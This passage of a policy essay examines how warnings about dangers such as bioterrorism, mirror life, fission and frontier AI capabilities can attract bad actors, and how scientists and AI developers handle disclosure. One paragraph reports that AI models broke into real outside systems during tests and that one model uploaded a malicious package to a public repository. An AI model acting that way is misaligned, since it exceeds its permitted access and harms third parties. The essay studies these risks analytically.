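Leitenberg argues that for a decade American officials "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk that terrorists would use biological agents. A common slogan was that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. He thinks the word "bioterrorism" also contributed to the exaggeration, because it let speakers credit small groups with abilities that only large state programmes had ever had.

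Exercises also overstated the danger. In Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, the organisers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, although the historical average was three. Starting from one case, the third round of infection would produce 1,000 new cases at the assumed rate and 27 at the historical rate. No player could have contained the outbreak, so the exercise was bound to look like a catastrophe.

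Leitenberg calls this exaggeration "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorists' interest in biological weapons. He notes the usual defence that politicians won't fund preparations unless somebody frightens them, and Congress did provide almost $30 billion in four years. But the alarm also misled the people it was supposed to protect. In 2001 the director of the World Trade Center said security advisers had told him to expect a chemical or biological attack, and he had bought protective suits for his staff.

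Leitenberg is more convincing about the exaggeration than about its effect on terrorists. His direct evidence for that effect is mainly the al-Qaeda memo, and Aum's programme came too early to support the claim. Officials could also have limited access to the materials. Leitenberg notes that from 1999, while Cohen was still in office, the Pentagon sold surplus laboratory equipment for about a tenth of its original cost, and middlemen resold some of it abroad.

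### The Geneva Protocol and Japan

The other standard example is Japan's biological weapons program. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan inferred from the ban that the Western powers thought biological weapons were useful, and this inspired it to develop its own. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* attributes the reasoning to Ishii Shiro, who later led the army's Unit 731. He thought that if the whole world was willing to outlaw such a weapon, it might help a country that wanted to expand. From 1928 he toured foreign countries to gather research, and he argued that bacteria were cheaper than conventional arms.

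Japan had the doctors, laboratories and money that al-Qaeda lacked, and its attacks in China killed almost all the people known to have died from biological warfare. If publicity led to those attacks, it did far more harm than anything Cohen said.

The causal claim is weaker than the one about al-Qaeda, because nobody cites a private memo in which Ishii says where he got the idea. He was also trying to sell a programme to his superiors, and a treaty signed by the great powers was a useful argument whether or not it had persuaded him. He could have got the idea elsewhere, since Germany had already used biological sabotage in the First World War. Governments could hardly have banned the weapon without naming it, so to avoid giving Ishii the hint they would have had to leave biological weapons out of the treaty.

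### The anthrax hoaxes of 1998 and 1999

A hoaxer can act on an idea with a phone call or a letter, without specialists or materials. Publicity should therefore prompt hoaxes more readily than real attacks, and it seems to have done so in the late 1990s. Two FBI officials, Burnham (1999), in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America*, and Caruso (2001), in *Bioterrorism*, told Congress how many cases the bureau had opened over threats or plots involving weapons of mass destruction.

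| Year | All such cases | Biological cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 74 | 22 |
| 1998 | 181 | 112 |
| 1999 | 267 | 187 |
| 2000 | 257 | 115 |
| 2001, before 11 September | 100 | 67 |

Most of the biological threats named anthrax. Tucker traces the first wave to February 1998, when police arrested Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacists, for allegedly threatening to release "military-grade anthrax" in Las Vegas. He had only a harmless veterinary vaccine. Tucker thinks sensational coverage of the arrest still made anthrax popular with people who wanted to frighten someone.

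A larger wave began that October. According to the CDC's *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management*, letters that supposedly contained anthrax reached health clinics in Indiana, Kentucky and Tennessee on the same day. In Indiana, emergency crews held 31 people for about three hours, washed them with soap and dilute bleach, and sent them to hospital for antibiotics. In December a 911 caller claimed to have contaminated the air system of a federal building in the Los Angeles area, and officials asked at least 1,200 people to go home and shower.

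*1999 WMD Terrorism Chronology* (Cameron, Pate and colleagues, 2000) lists 175 incidents worldwide in 1999 that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The United States had 104 of them, including 81 anthrax threats. The FBI's count is higher, probably because many threats never reached the news. One high-school student in New York State reportedly put about 700 others in quarantine for nearly ten hours because he wanted the day off. Apart from the hoaxes, the chronology lists only one anthrax incident anywhere, an attempt to acquire some, so the publicity had attracted many hoaxers but hardly anyone who tried to get the bacteria.

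Cameron and colleagues conclude that fear and publicity made further incidents more likely, though they add that American local news was easier to search online. Leitenberg blames the hoaxes on official and media hype since 1996. The timing fits his explanation only loosely. The FBI opened 22 biological cases in 1997, after at least a year of hype, and the number fell by nearly 40% in 2000, although he says the exaggeration continued. Coverage of particular threats and arrests seems to have mattered more than general talk about bioterrorism. Such coverage could also reduce hoaxes. Burnham told Congress that threats dropped across California immediately after the well-publicised arrests of two people for making them.

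In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing real anthrax, and the FBI then dealt with about 7,000 suspicious letters in less than two months. Many investigators assumed that the sender came from the US government's own biodefence programme. If that was right, the sender already had the skill, the materials and the idea, so it would have made little difference if the defence secretary had said less about the danger in public.

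### Claude Mythos and would-be hackers

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in spring 2026 looks at first like Cohen's bag of sugar. A well-known organisation told the world that its new model was alarmingly good at breaking into computers. At least one prominent commentator then repeated the model's 72% success rate against Firefox without the caveats. In September, Anthropic also reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. In one case, Mythos 5, a version of the model, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

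However, criminals and hostile states already knew that hacking can be profitable and that AI might help with it. They learned from the announcement how much better the best model had become. The announcement was therefore more what Bostrom calls an idea hazard than an attention hazard, because it showed that this level of capability was possible. Criminals who read it also couldn't use Mythos, because Anthropic had not released it generally. Al-Qaeda was in a similar position in 1999, having heard about a weapon it couldn't get.

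Defenders could also act on the news. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that by November organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found. A patch closes a particular hole, which a speech about anthrax could not do. But hurried patches can break things, and the US director of national intelligence blamed one for an outage at the National Security Agency.

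It isn't clear how much of this patching required a public announcement. Anthropic could have told software makers privately about the flaws in their products. But every bank and hospital that uses the software also has to install each patch, which often means interrupting a service people depend on, and an administrator who has heard nothing alarming may put it off. Attackers gain from that delay because they can learn from a published patch that the old version has a flaw.

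None of this shows whether the announcement drew in new attackers. Researchers could check this by comparing discussions on criminal forums before and after it. They could also look for hoaxes like those of the 1990s, since the easiest way to exploit fear of an AI hacker is to pretend to have one. Extortionists may bluff about AI attacks well before many of them can carry one out.

### Warnings that AI could help make biological weapons

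Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest way to get a biological weapon, and his programme failed largely because it lacked a good one. A warning that a chatbot can replace the specialist therefore unintentionally points to a way around the obstacle that stopped him. In the hypothetical example of the 100 groups, removing the need for a specialist made the warning ten times as dangerous.

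Such warnings can sound much like those Leitenberg criticised. In 2005 Senator Bill Frist said that a few technicians of "middling skill" could mount a major biological attack for a few thousand dollars, and Leitenberg called the speech a travesty. Twenty years later, Harmouch writes that even modestly trained people can now design pathogens with equipment anyone can buy, and that AI makes matters worse. Biotechnology has changed a great deal since Frist's speech, so she may be right even though he was wrong. But both claims would equally encourage a reader looking for a weapon.

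Hong and colleagues tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, and it didn't measure whether publicity makes anyone want to try. Still, anyone who claimed in 2025 that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker was probably overstating how easy the work had become, and the accurate account was more discouraging, as it was with al-Qaeda.

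That may not last, because the models in the trial are more than a year old and their successors are far more capable. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons of known kinds. If somebody repeated the trial with current models and found that novices now succeed, unskilled people would learn that their main obstacle had gone. The finding would be true, and more careful wording would not make it less attractive to them.

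The case for keeping quiet would then be much stronger than it was for Cohen, who could have reduced the danger simply by being accurate. But the laboratories and suppliers that control the materials would need to hear about the result quickly, as would other AI developers, whose models might give the same help.

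## How biologists have warned of dangers while withholding details

A warning has to reach the people who can reduce a danger, ideally without helping those who would exploit it. Biologists have been trying to give such warnings for at least 25 years, with mixed results.

### A virus that killed vaccinated mice

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that they had altered the mousepox virus and unexpectedly produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which killed more people in the twentieth century than all of that century's wars. Someone who altered smallpox in the same way might produce a virus that the human vaccine doesn't protect against.

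Lewis and colleagues report that some critics saw only danger in the result and thought the researchers should have kept it to themselves. The Australian government thought it safer to publish, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Other scientists at the same institution objected to the experiment itself because they thought anyone could have predicted the result. If so, a skilled weapons programme would have learned little from the paper that it couldn't have worked out, though a less skilled one may still have got the idea from it.

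Publication did help defenders, by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox. Nobody knows whether it helped anyone else. The benefits of publishing tend to appear in later papers, while a weapons programme that learned something useful would keep it secret, so the public record probably makes openness look somewhat safer than it is.

### The bird flu papers

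The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely passes between people, but it killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious among mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment.

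The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the two papers in full. The Dutch government tried to restrict Fouchier's paper with export controls. Opponents of publication feared that the details would make it much easier to build a dangerous strain. Supporters replied that people who monitor bird flu needed to know which genetic changes to look for, since the same virus might evolve naturally. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, the board reversed its position, and both papers appeared that year. Flu researchers had meanwhile suspended experiments of this kind. Most of that work later resumed under new rules for vetting proposals before funding.

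Fouchier had already described his result to a room full of scientists before the board objected. From the months of public argument that followed, everyone else learned which line of research the experts feared most. Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to hide information at a late stage can draw attention to it, and may even reward researchers who want notoriety. The disputed details became public after the board reversed its position, and by then far more people had heard of them than would normally notice a virology paper.

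### The toxin that other laboratories couldn't check

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, a nerve poison that governments already controlled as a possible weapon. They believed no existing antitoxin worked against it, so they asked to publish their findings without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed for the same reason.

Publishing the warning without the details looked responsible, but it also meant that few other laboratories could develop a treatment or check the claim. Some eventually obtained strains of the bacterium, and in 2016 they published results showing that the toxin was less novel than the researchers had reported and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Until then, anyone who relied on the original papers would have believed that the toxin was untreatable.

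In this case, withholding information led people to overestimate the danger, because the alarming conclusion was public but the evidence needed to correct it was not. The more usual risk of withholding information is that people will underestimate a danger.

Lewis and colleagues quote a scientist who, commenting on the later results, added that it is unethical to impede competing researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Someone who withholds data for safety may also keep it from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more.

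### Three principles for disclosure

Lewis and colleagues use these cases to argue that scientists should anticipate hazards before they begin an experiment, ask how much the results would help good and bad actors, and disclose the results in the way that most disadvantages the bad actors.

Scientists have more options if they anticipate hazards early. Before an experiment, they can choose a safer organism or decide not to go ahead, but after a conference talk they can only argue about what goes in the paper. Lewis and colleagues suggest that information is more hazardous if it adds a lot to what is already available, if it is the hardest missing piece, or if it can replace something that bad actors lack, such as money or a specialist. It can also become more hazardous as laboratory techniques get cheaper. When scientists are unsure, Lewis and colleagues favour caution, because underestimating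 a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. The botulinum case shows that overestimating a hazard can also do harm.

Who gains from disclosure depends on the discovery. Lewis and colleagues think the toxin's sequence could at worst have led to a new weapon of terror, since even state programmes had struggled to kill on a large scale with toxins. Faster checking therefore probably justified at least limited disclosure. The mousepox result could have led to a deliberate release of smallpox that vaccines couldn't stop, which could threaten civilisation, so the case for publishing it had to be stronger.

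The answer also depends on whether the likely bad actors are few and skilled or many and unskilled. Suppose, for illustration, that five state programmes each have a 90% chance of discovering some simple fact unaided. Publishing it would inform, on average, only 0.5 programmes that would otherwise have missed it. If the likely misusers are instead 1,000 amateurs who each have a 1% chance of discovering it, publication could inform an average of 990 who would have missed it. The difference matters only if the amateurs could use the fact.

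Scientists who want to put bad actors at a disadvantage can sometimes look for a middle way between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They can check who is asking for the details, or describe a discovery without pointing out how someone might misuse it. Papers also rarely convey the practical skill that laboratory work requires, and scientists can rely on that. Bird flu is a harder case because hiding the details from terrorists also hides them from people watching for a natural pandemic, and Lewis and colleagues count nature as one of the bad actors.

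### Esvelt's missing citations

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wants scientists to take care even with hazards that are already public. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses a team that built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments it had bought. Experts already knew this was possible, since other scientists had assembled much larger genomes. But most people would not have connected that work with deadly viruses until news stories about horsepox explained the connection.

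Later in the article, Esvelt observes that anyone with an internet connection can find dangerous biological information, some of it summarised on Wikipedia. He deliberately cites no sources for this because, he argues, each citation may seem nearly harmless, but together they make scattered technical details easy for everyone to find. He adds that a single well-meaning scientist can release something that nobody can take back.

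The drawback is that readers can't check a claim without sources. Esvelt's remark about Wikipedia is easy enough to believe without them, but it would be harder to accept a company's unsupported word that its new AI model can, or can't, help a beginner make a weapon.

Esvelt doesn't favour secrecy for all research. He and his colleagues consulted experts from several fields before describing a form of gene drive, a technique for spreading engineered changes through wild populations. The experts agreed that it would be difficult to misuse, and the team published, partly because they thought people deserved a say in research that would alter shared ecosystems. For more dangerous work, Esvelt proposes that independent experts review the plans in confidence. Such reviewers might have advised the horsepox team to report how well the virus worked as a vaccine without mentioning how they had made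 it.

He also wants every company that sells DNA to screen its orders against an encrypted list of dangerous sequences. No expert who contributed to the list would know what the others had added. Companies could then block an order for a dangerous virus without anybody publishing the reason. In 2018 screening was voluntary and missed about a fifth of the market. In June 2026, according to Legis1, life scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers were still asking Congress to make it mandatory.

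### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life overwhelmingly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop it, so it could spread through people, animals, crops and the wild.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they were safe. A 299-page technical report set out their reasoning. Two of the scientists note in *Think Global Health* that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. The group issued the warning when mirror bacteria were still, by their estimate, 10 to 30 years away.

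The scientists acknowledged in the report that drawing attention to something destructive isn't always the best way to deal with the threat. They did it mainly because they expected well-intentioned researchers to create mirror bacteria otherwise. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million for work on designing and building mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Someone who wanted to misuse the idea would have struggled to do it alone, since the group thought that creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project. Going public therefore gave bad actors little they could use soon, and made it less likely that respectable scientists would unknowingly do the work for them.

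A short, vague warning probably wouldn't have been enough. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, notes that scientists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, yet governments were still funding such projects in 2019. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* says enthusiasts had expected mirror organisms to be safe because they would not interact with other life. The people who wrote the 2024 report and article all doubted at first that mirror bacteria could flourish in the wild, and many changed their minds only after a long investigation. They could hardly expect other biologists to give up a research goal without seeing the argument.

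### After the warning

By July 2026, according to Ireland, no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have also ruled out paying for one. This is encouraging, because researchers and funders were the most important audience for the warning. But some of the scientists who issued it had given up their own plans before they published, so not all of the restraint resulted from the public warning.

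Others were not persuaded. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes two symposia in Japan, where researchers developed one of the main tools for building artificial cells. At the meeting in Tokyo, most participants saw no problem with creating mirror cells that were fragile enough to control, as long as laboratories contained them. Most of the researchers also resisted any "red line" that might cover their own work. At the other meeting, an expert on microbial evolution argued that the global threat might be relatively low. These scientists may be wrong, but they could dispute the danger because the warning included its evidence, whereas for years hardly anyone could dispute the danger of the botulinum toxin.

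Governments have been slower to respond. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found in July that governments had not yet set out policies on mirror life, and that few non-specialists had heard of it. RAND, the American research organisation behind that paper, published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) on the same day. The strategy calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills exist all over the world. It recommends openness, especially with China, but also great caution over any statement that might lead countries to compete. It also recommends that the United States promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects that somebody else is trying.

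It is too early to know whether the warning will attract a bad actor. American talk of anthrax drew al-Zawahiri's attention to a weapon that other people had already made, whereas nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. But Ireland reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, putting it within reach of more people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that AI may speed up that progress, although current models have little data on mirror molecules. The scientists who went public are relying on safeguards being in place before the technical obstacles disappear.

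### Could an AI have given the danger away?

Shortly before the warning appeared, Esvelt used it to test whether an AI model could reveal a danger that experts had not yet published. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes the test. Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror bacterium. None of them knew about the coming report. Ten could use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as well as the web, and two had only the web.

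The group with the AI averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and the two groups without it averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. But when Esvelt, who knew the answer, questioned Sonnet himself and tried not to give hints, its summary scored about 80. Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, scored 5 when he did the same.

Two people are too few for a useful comparison. Sonnet also graded the answers, and Esvelt admits that he may have unintentionally given the models hints. Still, the large gap suggests that Sonnet could reason about the danger with someone who already understood it, but was little help to biologists who didn't. Models have since improved greatly, so a similar secret might now be much easier to discover. Experts who know of an unpublished danger therefore have more reason to tell AI developers about it privately. At least one developer got advance notice of the mirror life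 report and ran its own, even smaller, test.

Esvelt also suggests a way to check models for a threat without revealing it to developers. One AI would hold many conversations with a new model, trying to draw out dangerous ideas. An expert would train another AI to recognise one particular threat, and that AI would search the transcripts and alert the expert if it found anything.

### How AI developers report biological risk

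In 2026, AI developers reporting on biological risk typically say whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's lower threshold. Such reports may describe the kinds of test and give some scores, but they leave out the most sensitive questions, the model's dangerous answers and a full account of where it failed.

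There are good reasons for these omissions. The questions could show a bad actor which steps experts consider hardest, and a list of the model's failures would show which steps still required help from elsewhere. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which might then pass the test by having memorised the answers. Esvelt was able to print his questions and marking scheme in full only because the scientists had already published the answers. He notes that very few tests of this kind are safe to disclose.

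But a verdict alone is hard to judge. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, announces that its model scored 55% on a confidential biology test and that its threshold is 60%. A reader can't tell whether the questions resemble the real work of making a weapon, or how hard Larkfield's staff tried to get good answers. In Esvelt's study, the same model scored about 28 with one group of users and 80 with him. If Larkfield's testers were no better than the first group, the model might be far more dangerous than a reader would conclude from its score.

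Someone outside the company therefore needs to see the questions and try the model. The botulinum error came to light only when other laboratories obtained the strains, and a mistaken assessment of an AI model could last just as long if no independent expert can repeat the test. In June 2026, according to Legis1, Anthropic proposed that frontier developers test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Such an agency could examine the dangerous material confidentially and tell the public whether it agreed with the developer's assessment.

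### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biologists' approach works best for AI when the information withheld is a detail that most people don't need, such as a model's instructions for a difficult laboratory step. It works less well for concealing that a model has some powerful general ability.

Restraint is probably easier before a market exists. Few companies would lose much money if nobody ever built a mirror bacterium. Participants at the Tokyo meeting compared it with human cloning, where an international ban has held and the benefits were limited. An AI developer that holds back a powerful model gives up revenue and may lose customers to its rivals. As one speaker in Tokyo pointed out, AI development sped up after the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Even in mirror biology, an industry scientist at the meeting expected companies to sell a mirror version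 of a common laboratory tool if customers wanted it, though probably only to approved customers.

AI capabilities also spread through products. A journal can keep a genetic sequence from its readers by leaving it out, but if a company leaves an ability out of its report and still sells the model, any customer may discover it. The company can later make the model refuse dangerous requests, whereas nobody can recall a published paper. It loses that advantage if it lets people download the model.

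Finally, rivals often rediscover an AI advance within months. This can happen in biology too, as Fouchier and Kawaoka showed, but the botulinum researchers kept their sequence from most other laboratories for much longer than an AI developer can expect to stay ahead. A few months of silence can still be useful if the developer uses them to warn people who can prepare, such as DNA suppliers and other AI companies. Otherwise, they will be no better prepared when a rival releases a model with the same ability.

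## Why silence about AI is hard to keep up

Even a few months of silence can be hard to keep up. People may notice the silence, or somebody else may reveal the secret. Announcing that something is too dangerous to share can make it famous. People who later learn how much they weren't told may not listen next time.

### The papers that stopped appearing

The atomic bomb is the best-known example of a secret given away by silence. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried about nuclear secrecy when there was still little to keep secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he suggested in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. British physicists disliked secrecy and thought his proposed chain reaction wouldn't work.

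In December 1938 scientists discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction might follow. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him to keep work on fission secret.

Szilard nearly succeeded anyway. By early April 1939 Fermi had reluctantly delayed his own papers, and physicists in Britain and Washington had promised to cooperate. Under the plan, journals would record when each paper arrived, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but would not print it until that seemed safe. Then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their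 governments.

American scientists began to censor themselves only in June 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. Within a few weeks, his committee was reading American papers on fission before publication and holding back the sensitive ones.

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, kept looking for new research while serving as an air force lieutenant. According to the encyclopedia biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he saw that articles on uranium had vanished from foreign journals and concluded that other countries were secretly building a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research.

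Flyorov correctly inferred from the silence that an American project existed, but his letter may not have made much difference. The official responsible for Soviet wartime science later recalled Flyorov's letters as an essential factor in the decision to start a bomb programme. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the one addressed to him. Soviet spies had also obtained better evidence, a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

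### When an audience should assume the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why silence can be revealing. Suppose every developer tests its model for danger and gets a score from 0 (harmless) to 100, with every score equally likely. A developer can publish its score or say nothing, but it can't fake one. Each developer wants the regulator to think its model is safe.

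If the regulator assumed that silent developers were average, it would give them a 50. Every developer with a score below 50 would then publish, because its true score is lower than the one the regulator would assume. That leaves only scores from 50 to 100 among the silent, so the regulator should now assume 75. Developers between 50 and 75 then publish too, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the most dangerous developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

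Unravelling can stop early if disclosure itself harms developers. Suppose that publishing a score does a developer as much harm as being thought ten points more dangerous, perhaps because rivals learn from it. A developer that scores 80 then does equally well either way, because publishing is as bad for it as being rated 90, and staying silent gets it rated 90, the average of the silent scores between 80 and 100. Developers above 80 therefore keep quiet. If publishing did less harm, fewer would stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that such harm prevents complete unravelling only if, for some developers, it outweighs the benefit of not being taken for the worst.

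Unravelling can also stop if the audience doesn't know whether a developer has any news. If half of all developers haven't run the test, and can't prove that they haven't, a silent developer may have no result to report. With the same scores and no cost of publishing, developers that score above about 59 can stay silent because the audience can't tell them from those that haven't run the test. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common theme in the research: unravelling fails when people can't prove that they have no evidence. A frontier developer has this problem because it can show outsiders the models it has but can't easily show that it has no others.

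The regulator must also be able to respond to small differences. Suppose it can only approve or block a model, and it approves any model it expects to score below 60. If it assumes that silent developers' models score 50, it will approve them all. Safe developers then have no reason to speak up, and dangerous ones benefit because the safe ones stay silent. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies audiences like this, with only a few possible responses.

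Real audiences are often less suspicious than the theory predicts. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), people played a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

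Developers who keep quiet out of fear of rivals may mislead the public more than they mislead those rivals. Rival laboratories and intelligence agencies study AI developers as part of their work and get plenty of feedback, so they should be fairly good at interpreting silence, while members of the public get much less practice.

### How much one silence reveals

Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that Larkfield, the invented developer, has crossed an important threshold, such as doubling the speed of its own research. They also know that it stays silent 80% of the time when it has crossed one, but only 10% of the time when it hasn't, because it wants to reassure people.

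In 1,000 such situations, Larkfield would have crossed the threshold in 200 and kept quiet in 160 of those. It would not have crossed in the other 800, and would have kept quiet in 80 of those. Larkfield would therefore have crossed in 160 of the 240 cases where it kept quiet, so outsiders who hear nothing should raise their estimate of the probability that it has crossed from 20% to 67%.

The same calculation gives very different answers for developers with other habits.

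| Developer's habit | Silent after a crossing | Silent without one | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually hides a crossing, usually reassures | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Always hides a crossing, reassures half the time | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| Always hides a crossing, seldom reassures | 100% | 90% | 22% |
| Never comments | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Boasts about most crossings | 10% | 50% | 5% |

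A developer that never comments reveals nothing by staying silent, because it would be silent whether or not it had crossed the threshold. The estimate that it has crossed therefore stays at 20%. A developer known for boasting can hide a crossing even more easily, because people expect it to announce one. If a developer is known for caution, its silence is harder to take as a sign that it hasn't crossed.

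Never commenting is difficult because Larkfield must also keep quiet when it has good news. In the 800 cases without a crossing, it would have to refuse to reassure a worried minister, even though the truth would help Larkfield. If it gives in, its next silence will reveal more. Larkfield also has to start keeping quiet early. Fission papers had been appearing regularly, so the halt in publication gave the American project away.

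Some organisations do manage to stay silent. The US Navy long refused to confirm or deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. The policy protected the secret but damaged the US alliance with New Zealand, which had decided to keep such weapons out of its ports. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because it couldn't get an assurance that there were none on board.

AI developers already come close to a policy of routine silence about methods. Anthropic says in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish research that makes AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Outsiders therefore learn little when Anthropic doesn't publish a particular training method. They would learn more if a company that always reported a certain test score suddenly left it out.

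### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

Even a company that stays silent can't control what others reveal. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. (Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that training ended in the summer.) Anthropic had about 50 employees, and a release could have made it famous. In a February 2026 podcast interview, reported by NDTV, Dario Amodei said the company had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

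OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the race began even though Anthropic had held Claude back. Anthropic released Claude the following March. Amodei thinks the delay probably gained the world "a few months" and probably lost his company the lead in consumer AI.

But OpenAI seems to have learned about Claude before the public did. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which carries reporting by Reuters, says rumours of Anthropic's project reached Altman in mid-November 2022. He told staff to get a chatbot out as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

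If that is right, and if Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude in August 2022, its restraint delayed the race by about four months. Keeping Claude completely secret might have delayed it by more than seven, so the rumours removed nearly half of the possible delay. They may also have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner than it would have if Anthropic had never built Claude. People who praise Anthropic's restraint and people who criticise it can both be right, because the first group usually compares it with an early release and the second with never building the model.

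The account depends on unnamed sources, and OpenAI may not have needed much encouragement. It already had several chatbot projects, and Altman had argued to his board on 1 October that releasing a model would discourage competitors. Still, the story is plausible, because a competitor that hears a rumour learns that something exists but not how good it is, and so may prepare for the worst.

Keeping such a secret is also hard because many people know it. Suppose each of 50 employees has a 1% chance each month of mentioning the model to an outsider. Over six months, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If each employee's monthly chance were only 0.1%, the total would still be about 26%, and with 500 employees it would be about 95% again. Real leaks aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, but large companies can't count on everyone's discretion.

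Joliot's refusal in 1939 shows another reason restraint by one group often fails. His team didn't believe that every laboratory would keep to Szilard's plan, and feared that others would publish first and get the credit and funding. An American news agency had also wrongly reported that a Washington team had already announced the French group's main finding. According to Weart, the French might have found the proposal more plausible if Fermi or another leading scientist had written to them about it.

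### GPT-2 and the fame of a withheld model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. News stories described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had already trained and released their own copy, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI was sincerely cautious, but by holding back the full model it also signalled to others that GPT-2 was worth copying.

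This was what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because OpenAI had already described the model in its paper, and withholding it drew attention to that work. It is hard to say how much difference this made, since researchers would have read the paper anyway and the sample texts OpenAI published were striking in themselves. The announcement probably had more effect on journalists and the public, few of whom would otherwise have noticed a new language model in 2019. There is little sign that this attention did much harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

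OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to study how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. Because nothing terrible happened, sceptics could still treat the original warning as a publicity stunt. That was unfair, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger doesn't appear, but they had an easy reply the next time a company withheld a model.

It has become even harder to withhold a model discreetly, because the delay of an important model is itself news. In 2026, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the US government had asked for a staged release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. Their article describes what Altman told staff in an internal question-and-answer session.

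A developer can avoid this kind of advertising by giving a dull reason for delaying a release, or no reason at all, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. But then it can't use the delay to warn anyone, and if people later discover the real reason, they will wonder what else it has hidden.

### When people find out

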